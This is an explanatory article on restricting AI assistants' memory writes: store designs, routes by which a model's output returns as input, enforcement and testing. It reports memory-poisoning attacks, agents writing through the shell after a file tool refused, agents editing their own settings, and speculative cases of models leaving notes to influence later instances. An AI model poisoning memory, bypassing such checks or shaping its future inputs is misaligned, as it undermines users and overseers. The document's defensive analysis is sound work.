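# Read-only, human-curated and append-only memory for AI assistants

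## What assistant memory is and why its writing is restricted

An AI assistant with long-term memory can use information from earlier conversations, such as a user's name, the conventions of a software project, or how far a task had got last week. The assistant's language model takes in text and produces more text, but it keeps nothing of the exchange after it responds. The assistant's memory is text that other software saves and later adds to the model's input.

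### Text that software saves and loads again

For each response, the model has only its context to go on: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents or saved notes that the software has added. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, which means that the developer sends the whole conversation again with every request, even within a single chat. The developer can make up Claude's earlier replies in that history, and the model will continue from them. A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation, but they delete it within an hour of its last use.

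When a new conversation starts, the model normally receives nothing from earlier ones. *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs* (Jeong, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions "I like reading" in one session and asks "What do I like?" two sessions later. A model that keeps nothing between sessions cannot answer. Jeong's method stores arrays of numbers that feed directly into the model's computations, but most existing systems store memory outside the model as plain text that a person can open and read.

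An episode is a stretch of interaction, usually one session, after which the model should start fresh. A memory store is text saved outside the model that software can load into the context of later episodes. An entry is one item in the store, such as a sentence about the user or a page of project notes. Retrieval means selecting entries and placing them in the context. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on agents (assistants that act through software tools), defines a memory system as a triple $(S, W, R)$, where $S$ is the store, $W$ is a write function that turns a context into an update of the store, and $R$ is a retrieval function that turns a query into a selection of entries.

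*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for the same kind of attack, also specifies the order of events. In session $t$, the software retrieves the text $c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $M_{t-1}$ is the store as the previous session left it, $x_t$ is the user's new request, and $\rho$ is the system's retrieval method. A model that helps write to the store therefore influences its own context in later sessions.

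In a self-edited memory, the assistant can add, change and delete entries as it works. Anthropic's *Memory tool* works this way. Claude writes a text request for an operation on a directory of files (view, create, replace, insert, rename, delete), and the developer's application can carry it out or refuse it, so Claude never accesses the disk directly. Switching the tool on automatically adds instructions for Claude to check its memory directory before doing anything else, record progress as it goes, and assume that its context might vanish at any moment.

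Suppose that in March a user asks an assistant with memory where to keep the deposit for a house she hopes to buy next year, and mentions that she would rather not gamble with it. The assistant answers and saves the entry "The user prefers cautious investments." In April, in a new session, she asks how to invest a pension that she will not touch for thirty years. The software finds the entry because it is about investing, and adds it to the context before the model responds. The context doesn't include the house, the deadline or how casual the remark was, so the model treats the entry as a general preference and recommends bonds.

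A comment on one sum of money came to be treated as a trait of a person, because the entry lasted longer than the conversation that would have shown its limits. This happened without bad faith or a broken component. *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), gives a similar case from programming: a user who picks Python for one prototype has not declared a permanent preference for it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 435 works, describes why such entries have so much influence. A stored record can guide an agent with the authority, scope and freshness it had when it was written, and systems rarely check these again. A months-old summary can override fresh evidence just because it ranks higher in retrieval.

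### Outside text that the assistant comes to trust

The April session would have gone the same way if a stranger had planted the sentence about cautious investments, and this is the security reason for restricting writes. Assistants read web pages, emails and documents that other people wrote, and some of those people are hostile. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in such material, hoping the model will follow them. If an assistant starts every session fresh, the damage to its context ends with the session. Ding and colleagues call this the episodic contract, under which a designer needs to check only today's prompt and tool permissions. Once the assistant can save what it reads, those checks are not enough, because instructions from an earlier session may still be in its memory.

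*MemoryDojo* assumes an attacker who controls only the result of one external tool call, such as the text of a web page. The attacker cannot control the user's requests, the developer's instructions, the memory software or any later tool results. But the poisoned result becomes part of the session's history, and the assistant can write material from that history into memory, where later sessions retrieve it.

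Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied a version in which a document, web page or code repository causes the assistant to store a fabricated memory about the user. The false entry can lie dormant and resurface in several later conversations. In their tests, assistants saved the false entries at rates of up to 99.8% with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 95% with the Chinese model Kimi-K2.6. The rate of completed attacks can be much lower, because a saved entry does harm only if it is later retrieved and influences the answer. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* tested six classes of attack on two agents and reports an average success rate of about 50%. It also found that existing defences against prompt injection fail to deal with memory poisoning.

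The attack works because information about the text's origin is lost. While the hostile page is in the context, the model or a filter may still treat it as somebody else's text. Once the assistant has restated it as a note about the user, it looks like every other note, and systems typically retrieve notes without verifying where they came from. An assistant that cannot write to its memory store cannot hide the origin of text in this way, although whoever does write to the store can still make the same mistake.

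### Episodes, myopia and a path between them

The other reason for restricting writes applies even when there is no attacker. It concerns alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Some alignment researchers would like systems to be myopic, meaning that their goals cover only the current episode. Such a system has no reason to work now toward a later outcome that its overseers would forbid.

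*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a program that recommends content and is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. The program can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its audience, for example by driving away users who are hard to predict. Changing the audience is an example of auto-induced distributional shift, in which an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. A myopic learner has no incentive to cause this shift, because the benefit arrives only later. An assistant with a writable memory can change its inputs much more directly, by writing them itself.

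Developers try to produce myopia mainly through training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes myopic training as training in which no outcome beyond a limited time horizon leads to an update of the model. A naive version might produce agents that cannot plan ahead. In a toy case from *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing a button earns an agent +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that counts only the current episode presses the button, while one that counts both equally does not. The dilemma exists only because an action in one episode affects the next. When sessions start fresh, there are few such connections between them, and a writable memory store adds one that can carry anything the model can put into words.

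Whether a model learns to use the connection depends on how its developers trained it, and is easy to misjudge. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is a natural-looking unit, such as one chat, after which the developers give a reward. The incentivized episode is the span over which training actually pressures the model to optimize, and it can be longer. Krueger and colleagues tested for such a gap with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own past self. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward in the current round but raises it in the next. An agent that optimizes only for present reward should defect every time, and some learning algorithms produced such agents. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, sometimes did not, even when set to ignore future rewards.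 Of the five agents whose learning curves Carlsmith reprints, two came to cooperate almost 90% of the time.

These were tiny agents in an artificial game, so the percentages are weak evidence about a modern assistant. But the results show that defining each chat as a separate episode does not make a model indifferent to the next chat. The concern would be greater for an assistant whose developers let its memory carry over between training sessions and rewarded the later ones, since useful and self-serving notes could then both increase its reward.

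Removing an incentive for multi-step reward hacking (scoring well by means the designers did not intend) does not guarantee that it never occurs, as *MONA* (2025) warns about its own myopic training method. A short-sighted agent could still hit on a harmful long-term strategy by luck, though *MONA* considers this highly unlikely in practice. Krueger and colleagues also tried changing the learner's surroundings. They rotated learners among copies of an environment so that none stayed long enough to profit from what it had set up. This worked in their simplest tests but failed in their simulated recommender. A limit on memory writes is a similar measure, because it leaves the model's motives unchanged and restricts what can carry over from one episode to the next.

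That path can carry influence even when the model has no motive. In the example of the entry about cautious investments, a guess the model made in March influenced what it did in April, though it wasn't aiming at anything. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that stateless models with an added memory will accumulate new beliefs and behaviors, and that their effective alignment may shift as a result. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, from the safety research group Redwood Research, argues that if one instance of a model happens to form a wish to influence the future, that wish gives it a reason to leave notes for later instances, so such wishes are more likely than others to spread. Audits before release could miss the problem because the memory store fills up only afterwards. Redwood called the risk speculative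 and knew of no clear example. The alignment case for restricting writes therefore rests on reasoning and toy experiments, while the security case is supported by measured attacks on current models.

### Four ways to limit the writing

DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, proposes that AI agents should not be able to edit their own memories at all, partly to keep those memories accurate. DeChant also points out that an agent whose reward depends on what it reports from memory may find it easier to alter the memory than to do better work. But something has to give each new memory its initial form, and DeChant wants users to be able to add and delete memories, while admitting that this is in some tension with leaving them intact. The ban on self-editing leaves open who should write memories, and designers have come up with four main answers.

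Read-only memory is a store that the assistant can read but has no permission to change. Its contents come from another source, such as a company that loads its reporting standards before any session runs. The assistant can't save a hunch about an investor there, though whoever fills the store could add it.

In a human-curated memory, a person writes the entries or approves them before they take effect. The assistant may propose "The user prefers cautious investments", but the user can delete the entry or change it to apply only to the house deposit.

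In another design, a separate summarizer, usually a language model itself, turns past conversations into memory entries. The assistant that talks to the user never edits the store. ChatGPT's background memory is similar. The developer Simon Willison (2025) describes it as automatically including relevant details from summarized earlier conversations.

An append-only log is a record that lets software add items but not change or remove them. It can still contain a wrong note, but if it also holds the conversation, the user's own words about the house deposit stay on file next to the note, and the assistant cannot remove them.

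Real systems combine these designs. *Using agent memory*, Anthropic's guide to its hosted agents, explains that a session can attach up to eight stores with different access settings. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of a read-only store for a whole organization and a writable store for each user. The system keeps an unalterable version of every change to the writable stores for at least 30 days. A separate "dreaming" session can consolidate a cluttered store into a new one without modifying the original.

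The coding assistant Claude Code also combines human and model writing in its memory. People write standing instructions in CLAUDE.md files, Claude writes a second set of notes called auto memory, and both are loaded into the context at the start of every session. According to Anthropic, Claude treats both as context, not as enforced configuration. A developer can also have Claude draft the first CLAUDE.md and then refine it by hand. Any wording the developer doesn't change is Claude's own, but Claude will read it in every later session as part of the human instructions. Similarly, a summarizer may work from transcripts in which the assistant wrote half the words. These cases raise the question of whether limits on writing remove a model's influence on its later inputs or only narrow and delay it.

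## Finding every route from the model's output to its later input

Before choosing a restriction, a designer or auditor has to list the routes it might apply to. A route is a causal path from something the model outputs to something it later receives as input. The half-edited CLAUDE.md file is one route, and it would remain one even if Claude could no longer write to it.

### Permission and influence

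An auditor can usually tell by reading the configuration whether the model has permission to call a function that changes the store. To find out whether the model has influence, meaning that a different output would have changed some later context, the auditor has to follow text through the whole system, including the parts that nobody calls memory.

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives a formula that helps to separate the two:

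$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

Here $M_t$ is the memory at step $t$, $x_t$ is the input, $a_t$ is the agent's reply or action, $o_t$ is feedback from the environment, and $r_t$ is any reward-like signal. Even if the update function $U$ belongs to a program that the agent has no permission to call, the agent's reply is still an input to $U$. Removing $a_t$ from the inputs would not stop the reply from influencing memory, because the feedback and the user's next message are partly responses to it.

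A model can be allowed to write to memory without influencing anything later. For example, notes that one of Anthropic's hosted agents writes to a store have no effect if nobody attaches the store to a later session or reads it again. OpenAI's *Memories*, a guide to the memory of the coding agent Codex, describes separate switches for generating memories from new conversations and for loading existing memories into future sessions. With only the first switched on, a background process keeps writing notes that Codex does not load. Those notes could still influence Codex later if someone turns on the second switch.

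A model's influence on its memory is harder to spot when the model has no permission to write there. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated 80 sessions between a support agent and each of 300 users. A language model played the users, whose 24 personal attributes (age, occupation, health insurance and so on) came from US census records. The agent had no function for writing to memory. After each session, a separate call to the agent's model summarized the transcript, with instructions to record only what the user had said and to leave out the assistant's assumptions.

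The summaries still picked up some of those assumptions. Counting each attribute in each summary they checked as one case, the researchers found information recorded in about 17% of cases. In about 2% of all cases, the recorded value had appeared only in the agent's replies, and the user had not contradicted it.

They also tested whether different replies would have led to a different record. When they removed mentions of personal attributes from a reply and sampled the user's next message again, the share of messages that stated an attribute outright fell from 20.3% to 16.8%. In a longer test, an editing model removed every mention of randomly chosen attributes for ten sessions. A model could newly infer 58 attributes per 1,000 from the record, compared with 96 per 1,000 for attributes left alone. So the agent's wording changed what users said, which changed the record that the agent read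 in the next session. A pilot with eight human participants found an effect in the same direction, but it was too small to show how strong the effect is in ordinary use.

### Six routes to look for

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a paper on attacks, offers a starting list of four write channels, distinguished by what triggers a write and what decides its content. In a direct write, the agent stores a particular text that someone told it to save. The other three channels are inferred writes, in which the model's judgment helps decide what to store. The agent may follow a standing instruction to save anything relevant, summarize the conversation when the context fills up or the session ends, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. An auditor concerned with the model's own influence should look hardest at inferred writes, because the model chooses their wording.

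The most visible route is the memory tool call, which an application carries out for the model. A lot of text can pass this way, because one store on Anthropic's hosted platform holds up to 10,000 entries. Writes stay in sync across sessions that share a store, so a note can also reach another session that is already running.

Ordinary file writes can also carry a model's output into its later input, without a special memory tool. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) describes personal agents that write their memory to a plain file, such as MEMORY.md. Software puts the file's content into the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the context), so no search is needed to retrieve an entry. Anthropic's hosted agents use the same file tools for memory and for everything else. An agent that cannot write to its memory directory may still be able to leave a comment in the code or a paragraph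 in a README file. Disk space is rarely a limit, and the text can stay there for months until a later session opens the file. This route is closed only if the software discards the files between sessions or if later sessions cannot read them.

Saved transcripts can return the model's output to it without the model deciding to save anything. According to Anthropic's *Work with sessions*, its agent software automatically writes every prompt, tool call, tool result and response to disk. Anthropic's *Manage sessions* says that Claude Code loads this history again when someone resumes a session. If the software had compacted a long conversation, Claude gets the last summary, any messages the summary left out, and everything since. An active goal and any scheduled tasks that have not expired also come back. The whole conversation can return word for word, up to the size of the context, seconds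 or weeks later. Resuming a session puts the old text back in the context even if the designer meant the model's state to start fresh, whether or not the resumed session counts as the same episode.

Summaries carry less text back to the model and take longer to do so. In Codex, a background process summarizes a conversation once it has been idle for a while. *Codex CLI Memories* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the summary loaded into later sessions is limited to about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 English words, while a longer file stays available for searching. Codex also has a setting that keeps conversations involving web searches or outside tools out of memory generation. The setting blocks much of the text that strangers could plant but does nothing about the model's own words. ChatGPT has no separate storage limit on what it can draw from past chats. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*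 warns that the summary shown to users may omit details, so an auditor who reads only that page will underestimate what can return.

People also write entries after reading the model's answers. A ChatGPT user may correct the memory summary or add a custom instruction, and a programmer may paste Claude's advice into a project's guidelines. The added text ranges from a few words to a pasted document, and the delay depends on the person. Access controls can't close this route without preventing people from maintaining the store, but a designer can narrow it by changing what the model says. When Kaneko and colleagues told the agent not to state or presuppose personal attributes unless the user raised them, the share of replies with such mentions fell from 54% to 12%. A model could then infer about as much about users from the record as it could when the agent had no memory, and most of the gain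 in answer quality remained.

The last route, retrieval statistics, carries no new text. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) lists search indices and recent usage patterns among what systems write back. *Memory Lifecycle Management* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how, in Codex, software raises a memory's usage count each time the model cites it, and the next consolidation ranks memories first by this count. The model's output can therefore affect which old entries it sees later, even if it can't edit them.

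More than stored text can carry over. Ding and colleagues include permissions, credentials, triggers and commitments made to the outside world, such as a calendar reminder or a half-completed purchase. An assistant that schedules a task for next week has arranged part of its own future input. Such routes are worth listing even if the current model doesn't use them, since Krueger and colleagues warn that a seemingly harmless change to a learning algorithm can expose an incentive that the earlier version did not act on.

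### The lifecycle as a checklist

An auditor who lists routes by feature name will miss any route that has no name. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a memory into six phases, and an auditor can check each one for where the model's output enters.

In the write phase, content enters long-term memory through an instruction, a summary, an observation or another agent. In the store phase, software indexes, merges, compresses and discards entries. A guess may gain authority when the software merges it into a general lesson. The retrieve phase decides which entries reach the context. In the execute phase, those entries affect plans and tool use, and the results can then be written to memory. In the share and propagate phase, content moves between agents, users and sessions. Lin and colleagues cite experiments with agents that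 had harmful goals in their system prompts. When the experimenters disabled the memory interface, some of these agents passed the goals on through shared files. The forget and roll back phase covers deletion and the restoration of earlier states. It is also a route back to the model, because a summary or an old snapshot can restore a deleted entry.

The survey also sets five requirements for governing a memory:

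- Write authorization requires every entry to have an authenticated source and to pass an explicit check before the system commits it. In symbols, every entry $m$ in the memory $M_t$ must satisfy $\mathrm{src}(m) \neq \bot$ (the source is not missing) and $\mathrm{auth}_W(\mathrm{src}(m), m, t_w(m)) = 1$, where $t_w(m)$ is the time of the write.
- Provenance visibility requires a record, open to an authorized auditor, that traces each entry through every summary and merger back to the original write. A simple measure is the fraction of entries that the auditor can trace.
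- Principal-scoped retrieval requires a search to return only entries that the requesting person or agent (the principal, $\pi$) may see: $R(q, \pi, M_t) \subseteq \{m \in M_t : \pi \in \mathrm{scope}(m)\}$ for every query $q$.
- Rollbackability requires recovery points from which the operator can restore an earlier memory, with later deletions and changes in access rights still in force.
- Verified forgetting requires that, after a deletion, probing the system exposes the deleted content with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, a limit fixed before the test.

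An assistant that remembered almost nothing could do well on most of these, so Lin and colleagues also require the assistant to perform better on tasks that need memory when its memory is on than when it is off.

Write authorization controls who may write to memory, so a system can fully satisfy it while the model still influences what memory contains. An approved summarizer that runs every night passes the check each time, but Lin and colleagues point out that an authorized summarizer can turn a user's tentative remark into an apparent fact. Provenance visibility comes closer to tracking influence, but it can miss what led to the recorded source. In Kaneko's simulations, many entries would trace back correctly to a user's statement, but the trail would not show that the agent's assumption had prompted that statement. Much also depends on what the auditor counts as part of the system. Lin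 and colleagues want to include logs, summaries, indices and snapshots, as well as files, pending plans and cached working state when these carry the information in question.

### A customer-support assistant

For example, a shop might have a support assistant that answers questions about orders and refunds. Staff keep the refund rules in a policy store that the assistant can read but not edit. Each night a summarizer turns the day's chats into a short note on each customer, and the assistant sees the note when that customer returns. The chat software saves every conversation and reloads it if the customer reopens the same case. The assistant works in a temporary folder that the software wipes after each chat. The policy search ranks pages partly by how often the assistant has cited them.

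| Route | Who performs the write | How much can pass | How long it takes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory tool call | Nobody: the policy store rejects the model's writes | Nothing | Does not apply | Closed |
| Ordinary file write | The model, in a temporary folder | Nothing that outlasts the chat | Does not apply | Closed |
| Saved transcript | The chat software | The whole conversation | Minutes to weeks, until the customer reopens the case | Open |
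| Nightly summary | The summarizer | A short note per customer | Until the next morning, or the customer's next visit | Narrowed |
| Entries by staff | Employees who maintain the policies | A sentence to a page | Days to months | Narrowed |
| Retrieval statistics | The search software | No text, only the order of the pages | Until a later search | Narrowed |

A permissions review would find little wrong here, because the assistant can't write to the policy store, only the summarizer writes customer notes, and named employees own the policies. But the review would miss the saved transcript, the only fully open route in the table. The transcript is saved without a write request from the model, and the shop probably files it under chat history or customer service records.

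Suppose that on Monday the assistant tells a customer she has 60 days to return a coat, when the rule is 30. She reopens the case on Thursday, and the software loads the transcript, so the model's input now contains both the rule and its own earlier promise. The promise is more specific to her case, and she is likely to quote it, so the model may well repeat the mistake.

Monday's night-time summary may already have accurately recorded the customer's statement that she expects a 60-day return period. If a dozen customers complain about similar promises, a manager may add a 60-day exception to the policy store out of goodwill. The assistant would then read its own error as official policy, even though it never had write access.

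The shop could narrow the transcript route by reloading only the customer's messages and the order records, though her messages might still repeat the promise. To close it, the shop would have to start every case afresh and ask customers to explain themselves again. The shop also needs to check the two closed routes, which stay closed only if the policy store blocks the model's writes and the software wipes the folder.

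## Making a store read-only and enforcing it

The shop's policy store is read-only for the assistant only if someone has configured it that way and the assistant has no other way to change the same text. The designer first divides memory into stores by owner and purpose, then withholds write permission wherever the assistant only needs to read. The designer also decides which stores a session has before it starts, and enforces the restrictions in software that the model can't change. Finally, someone has to test the restrictions by trying to get around them.

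### Dividing memory by owner and purpose

Access settings usually apply to a whole store, so text that different people own, or that different programs may change, belongs in different stores. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, set out permissions as an access matrix, with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. The shop's matrix might look like this:

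| | Refund policies | Customer notes | Saved transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support assistant | Read | Read | Read, when a case reopens |
| Nightly summarizer | No access | Read and write | Read |
| Chat software | Read | Read | Read and write |
| Policy staff | Read and write | Read | Read |

The assistant's row contains no write permission. The summarizer can write customer notes but can't change the refund rules, so an error in a summary affects only that customer's notes.

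Anthropic suggests using separate stores in Claude Managed Agents, its service for hosted agents, for different teams, projects and lifespans of material, as well as separating shared stores from per-user ones.

### Attaching a store without write permission

In Managed Agents, a developer creates a store, can fill it with documents before any agent runs, and attaches it to a session. The store then appears as a directory in the session's sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent's commands run. For the support assistant, the relevant part of the configuration would look roughly like this, with made-up names in place of the real store IDs:

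```yaml
resources:
  - type: memory_store
    memory_store_id: refund-policies
    access: read_only
  - type: memory_store
    memory_store_id: notes-on-this-customer
    access: read_only
```

The default for `access` is `read_write`, so a developer who leaves out the `access` lines lets the assistant edit the refund policies. With `read_only`, the filesystem rejects any attempt to write to the directory.

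Developers attach stores when they create the session and can't add or remove any while it runs, so nothing a user or a hostile web page tells the agent can change the list. The software also adds each store's access mode to the system prompt. This may save the agent some failed writes, but the restriction doesn't depend on the prompt.

In the June 2026 version of the guide, Anthropic warned that the default setting leaves a store open to memory poisoning if the agent handles untrusted input, such as user prompts, web pages or third-party tool output. It advised `read_only` for reference material, shared lookups and any store the agent doesn't need to modify. The service is still in beta, and its limit on entries rose fivefold between June and November, but the default and the enforcement by the filesystem stayed the same.

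A vendor can also allow writes and inspect each one. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) describes an attack in which an assistant reads a document containing hidden instructions and does nothing unusual at first. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions, and the assistant updates its memory with the attacker's text. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, classifiers look for malicious content and strip it before it reaches memory, and a further check looks for signs that an explicit memory write doesn't fit the task. This keeps useful writes possible, but unlike a read-only store, it depends on the classifiers recognizing every disguised malicious write.

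Read-only access to memory is an old idea by the standards of this field. LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models, had a wrapper class, ReadOnlySharedMemory, that let code read an existing memory without changing it. LangChain's *readonly* reference page now lists it in the "classic" package, and LangChain has deprecated the base class for its old memory components. Such a wrapper restricts only the code that uses it, so any other code with access to the underlying memory can still change it.

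### Why an instruction in the prompt is not enforcement

The easiest restriction to add is a sentence in the system prompt, such as "Never change the refund policies." Most current models would usually obey it. Security researchers still use a test from Anderson's report to judge whether anyone should rely on such a restriction.

The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some of them might write programs to attack it. Anderson's panel recommended building such systems around a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a user or program to use a resource against a list of permitted uses. The monitor must be tamper-proof, so that the programs it controls can't alter it; non-bypassable, so that the check runs every time; and verifiable, meaning small enough for people to analyze and test completely. Anderson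 found that GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, didn't meet these requirements. It suspended its memory checks while doing some work on a user's behalf, and with its supporting software it ran to 200,000–300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to examine fully.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same test to defences for AI agents. An instruction in the prompt failed all three parts. The model may not follow it. Web pages, emails and tool results enter the same input and can contain text that overrides it. And nobody can establish by inspecting a neural network that it will always comply. A sandbox run by the host computer passed all three parts. Hooks, small programs that intercept a tool call before it runs, passed the first two and partly met the third.

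Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* makes the same distinction for Claude Code. It recommends settings for technical enforcement, CLAUDE.md for guidance, and a hook for blocking an action regardless of what Claude decides. It also warns that Claude follows long instruction files less reliably and may choose arbitrarily between two conflicting rules.

A read-only store is meant to limit what the model can do to its own later inputs, and a limit that works only while the model cooperates fails in the cases the designer wanted it for. Good behavior by the model does often make up for a missing lock. In one experiment, Li and colleagues checked whether agents would overwrite a change that someone else had just made to a file. Most of the tools had no check against this, yet the model kept the other person's change in all 99 valid runs, by rereading the file or adding to its end.

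A second model that approves or refuses each action is a partial improvement. Li and colleagues fed broken replies to the monitors in two coding agents, and the monitors blocked the action every time. But both monitors read text the agent had written, so the agent could in principle influence their decisions.

### Checks that cover one tool and miss another

In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li and colleagues looked in AI agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from standard textbooks on operating systems, such as file permissions, memory limits and audit logs. They found 65 missing, most of them protections, and only 11 present in essentially the same form. Agents could read files, start programs and keep notes much as an operating system does, but lacked most of the safeguards that operating systems acquired over five decades. Of the eight mechanisms for persistent state, which includes memory,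 six were missing.

Most of these verdicts rest on documentation and source code. For 25 mechanisms, the researchers also ran 13 experiments on three coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. In some runs, a script issued the tool calls, which showed whether the software would block an action regardless of what a model decided. In others, a real model issued them. The results matched the earlier analysis for 16 mechanisms, refined it for seven and changed the verdict for two from missing to present but weakly protected.

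Most important for a read-only store, the access checks sat in individual tools and did not cover the whole process. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder even in the most permissive mode, but in that mode a shell command could write there in all three agents. In all five runs with a real model, none of which involved an attacker, Gemini CLI's agent wrote the file through the shell to finish its task, four times after the file tool had refused.

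The experiments also confirmed two routes from the previous section. In all three products, text that an agent wrote to a memory file was loaded as input in the next session, and a note in the user's personal file was loaded in every project. When a session was resumed, all three agents also loaded a forged record from the saved transcript as though the user had typed it, in eight of eight runs each. A shop that locks its policy store but leaves its transcripts editable has left the more persuasive of the two exposed, since a model is likely to give a user's own words a good deal of weight.

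In the most permissive mode, all three agents could also edit their own settings files, though the researchers did not test whether the changes took effect. An agent that can edit the file containing its read-only rule might be able to remove the rule.

The study used one model in non-interactive runs of particular product versions, usually with five repetitions, and did not measure how often real attacks succeed. Some of the gaps will close as the products change. The general lesson about tools and processes predates these products and will probably still apply after they are gone.

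In Claude Code, it is easy to block one way of writing to a file and leave another open. According to a University of Vermont guide to Claude Code's permissions, Claude reaches a user's files through built-in file tools and through the shell with the programs it starts, and separate rules govern the two. Anthropic provides a sandbox in which the operating system restricts shell commands and everything they launch, but it is off by default. Anthropic notes that the built-in file tools run outside the sandbox and follow permission rules instead. Even with the sandbox on, shell commands can by default write to the current working directory, where a project's CLAUDE.md normally sits. To make that file read-only, a developer needs a permission rule for the file tools and a matching sandbox restriction for the shell.

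Managed Agents mostly avoids this problem, because the filesystem rejects a write to a read-only store whichever tool attempts it. However, anyone with the right key can still edit a store directly through the API. Some customers run the agent's commands on their own machines, and Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* tells them to keep the Claude API key off the machine that runs the tools, where the agent's tool calls could read it. An agent that obtained the key might be able to edit the store through the API, bypassing the read-only directory.

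### Testing the restriction

Asking the assistant to edit the store and watching it decline proves little, since the refusal may come from the model. Li and colleagues counted an action as blocked only after confirming that the agent had attempted it, and judged the result from the state of the files, without relying on what the tools reported. A tester of a Managed Agents store could proceed in the same way:

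1. Record the content hash of every entry. This is a short code computed from the text, and it changes if the text does.
2. Attempt a harmless edit with every tool that can write, including the shell. If the agent can start sub-agents, try from one of those too: in Li and colleagues' tests, sub-agents could write wherever their parent could.
3. Look in the session's event stream to confirm that each attempt took place and what came back.
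4. Compare the hashes, and check the store's version history for changes attributed to the session.
5. Run the same attempts on a copy of the store with write permission. If nothing changes there either, the test is broken.

On self-hosted machines, the agent sees a local copy of the store in a directory that a worker program keeps in sync with the store at Anthropic. The tester should check both the local copy and the store, and repeat the whole test after an update to the agent software or its tools, because a new tool can provide a new way to write to the store.

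### What a fixed store achieves and gives up

Passing the test shows that one session can't change the store, but another session with write permission still can, and read-only sessions will see the changes. The shop's customer notes work this way by design, since the summarizer updates them every night. Anderson pointed out that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. This applies to everyone and everything with write access to a read-only store.

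A store is fixed only if no person or program writes to it while it is in use. Anthropic's archive function makes a store read-only, but it also stops developers from attaching the store to new sessions. The operator instead has to give every session read-only access, keep the keys that can edit the store away from agents, and replace the content only in deliberate releases.

In the notation used earlier, a read-only store $M_t$ equals its initial version $M_0$ in every session, and the assistant retrieves $c_t = \rho(M_0, x_t)$. No output in any session can alter $M_0$. However, the user's request $x_t$ may still contain the assistant's earlier words, and so may any part of $M_0$ that a model drafted before the store was locked.

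The store also can't improve between releases. Suppose the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14. Until someone releases a new version, the assistant will tell every customer they have 30 days, with an official document to support it. An employee can correct the assistant on Monday and see the same mistake on Tuesday. Anthropic advises Claude Code users to review their instruction files periodically for outdated rules, and to add an entry when Claude makes the same mistake a second time. With a fixed store, this upkeep falls entirely on people, and the assistant loses whatever it would have gained from its own notes.

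When a store has outgrown its purpose, Anthropic suggests attaching it as read-only alongside a fresh store with write permission for new material. This compromise would also work here. The shop's assistant could then note on Monday that the return period is now 14 days, but it could also note that the period is 60 days because a customer insisted on it. On Tuesday, both the official policy and the note would be in the assistant's context, and making the policy store read-only would not determine which one the model relied on.

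## Controlling retrieval from a store the model cannot write

A read-only store determines which entries an assistant can read, but if the model writes the search queries, it still chooses part of its own context. Suppose the shop's policy store has grown to 10,000 entries, including the 30-day return rule and an old exception for customers whose parcels arrived late. A customer asks whether she can send back a coat after six weeks. If the assistant searches for "return period for coats", it reads the rule, but if it searches for "exceptions for late returns", it reads the exception and may well grant her one.

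### Who picks the entries

The simplest arrangement is to load the whole store with every request, so the model does not choose what to retrieve. This works well for a page of house rules but badly for 10,000 entries, which at 50 tokens each would add half a million tokens each time.

With fixed retrieval, software uses the user's message as the search query and loads the best matches before the model responds. If the ranking method stays the same, the same message and store always give the same entries. However, the software often misses relevant entries. In *MemX*, Sun (2026) tested this kind of pipeline on 500 questions about long chat histories. With the histories split into 220,349 short facts, a correct one appeared among the top five results for 51.6% of the questions. In a smaller test, a question about which metric should matter besides budget retrieved only the entry about budget.

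*Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) found that ordinary retrieval never returned 54% of the entries that questions on one benchmark required, and 67% on another. Returning more entries recovers the missed ones only slowly. In Mem0, a deployed memory system, stores held 291 entries on average, and the software would have had to return 138 to recover half of those it had missed.

Fixed retrieval also doesn't shut the model out completely, because the query is the user's message, which may repeat the assistant's earlier words.

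In a third arrangement, a separate component, perhaps a smaller language model, reads the conversation and decides what to fetch. It can split a question in two or try different wording, which a fixed query can't. The assistant writes no queries, but if the component reads the assistant's replies, they still affect what it fetches. A designer can reduce this influence by passing it only the user's messages. If the component is the same model with a different prompt, it may well share the assistant's leanings.

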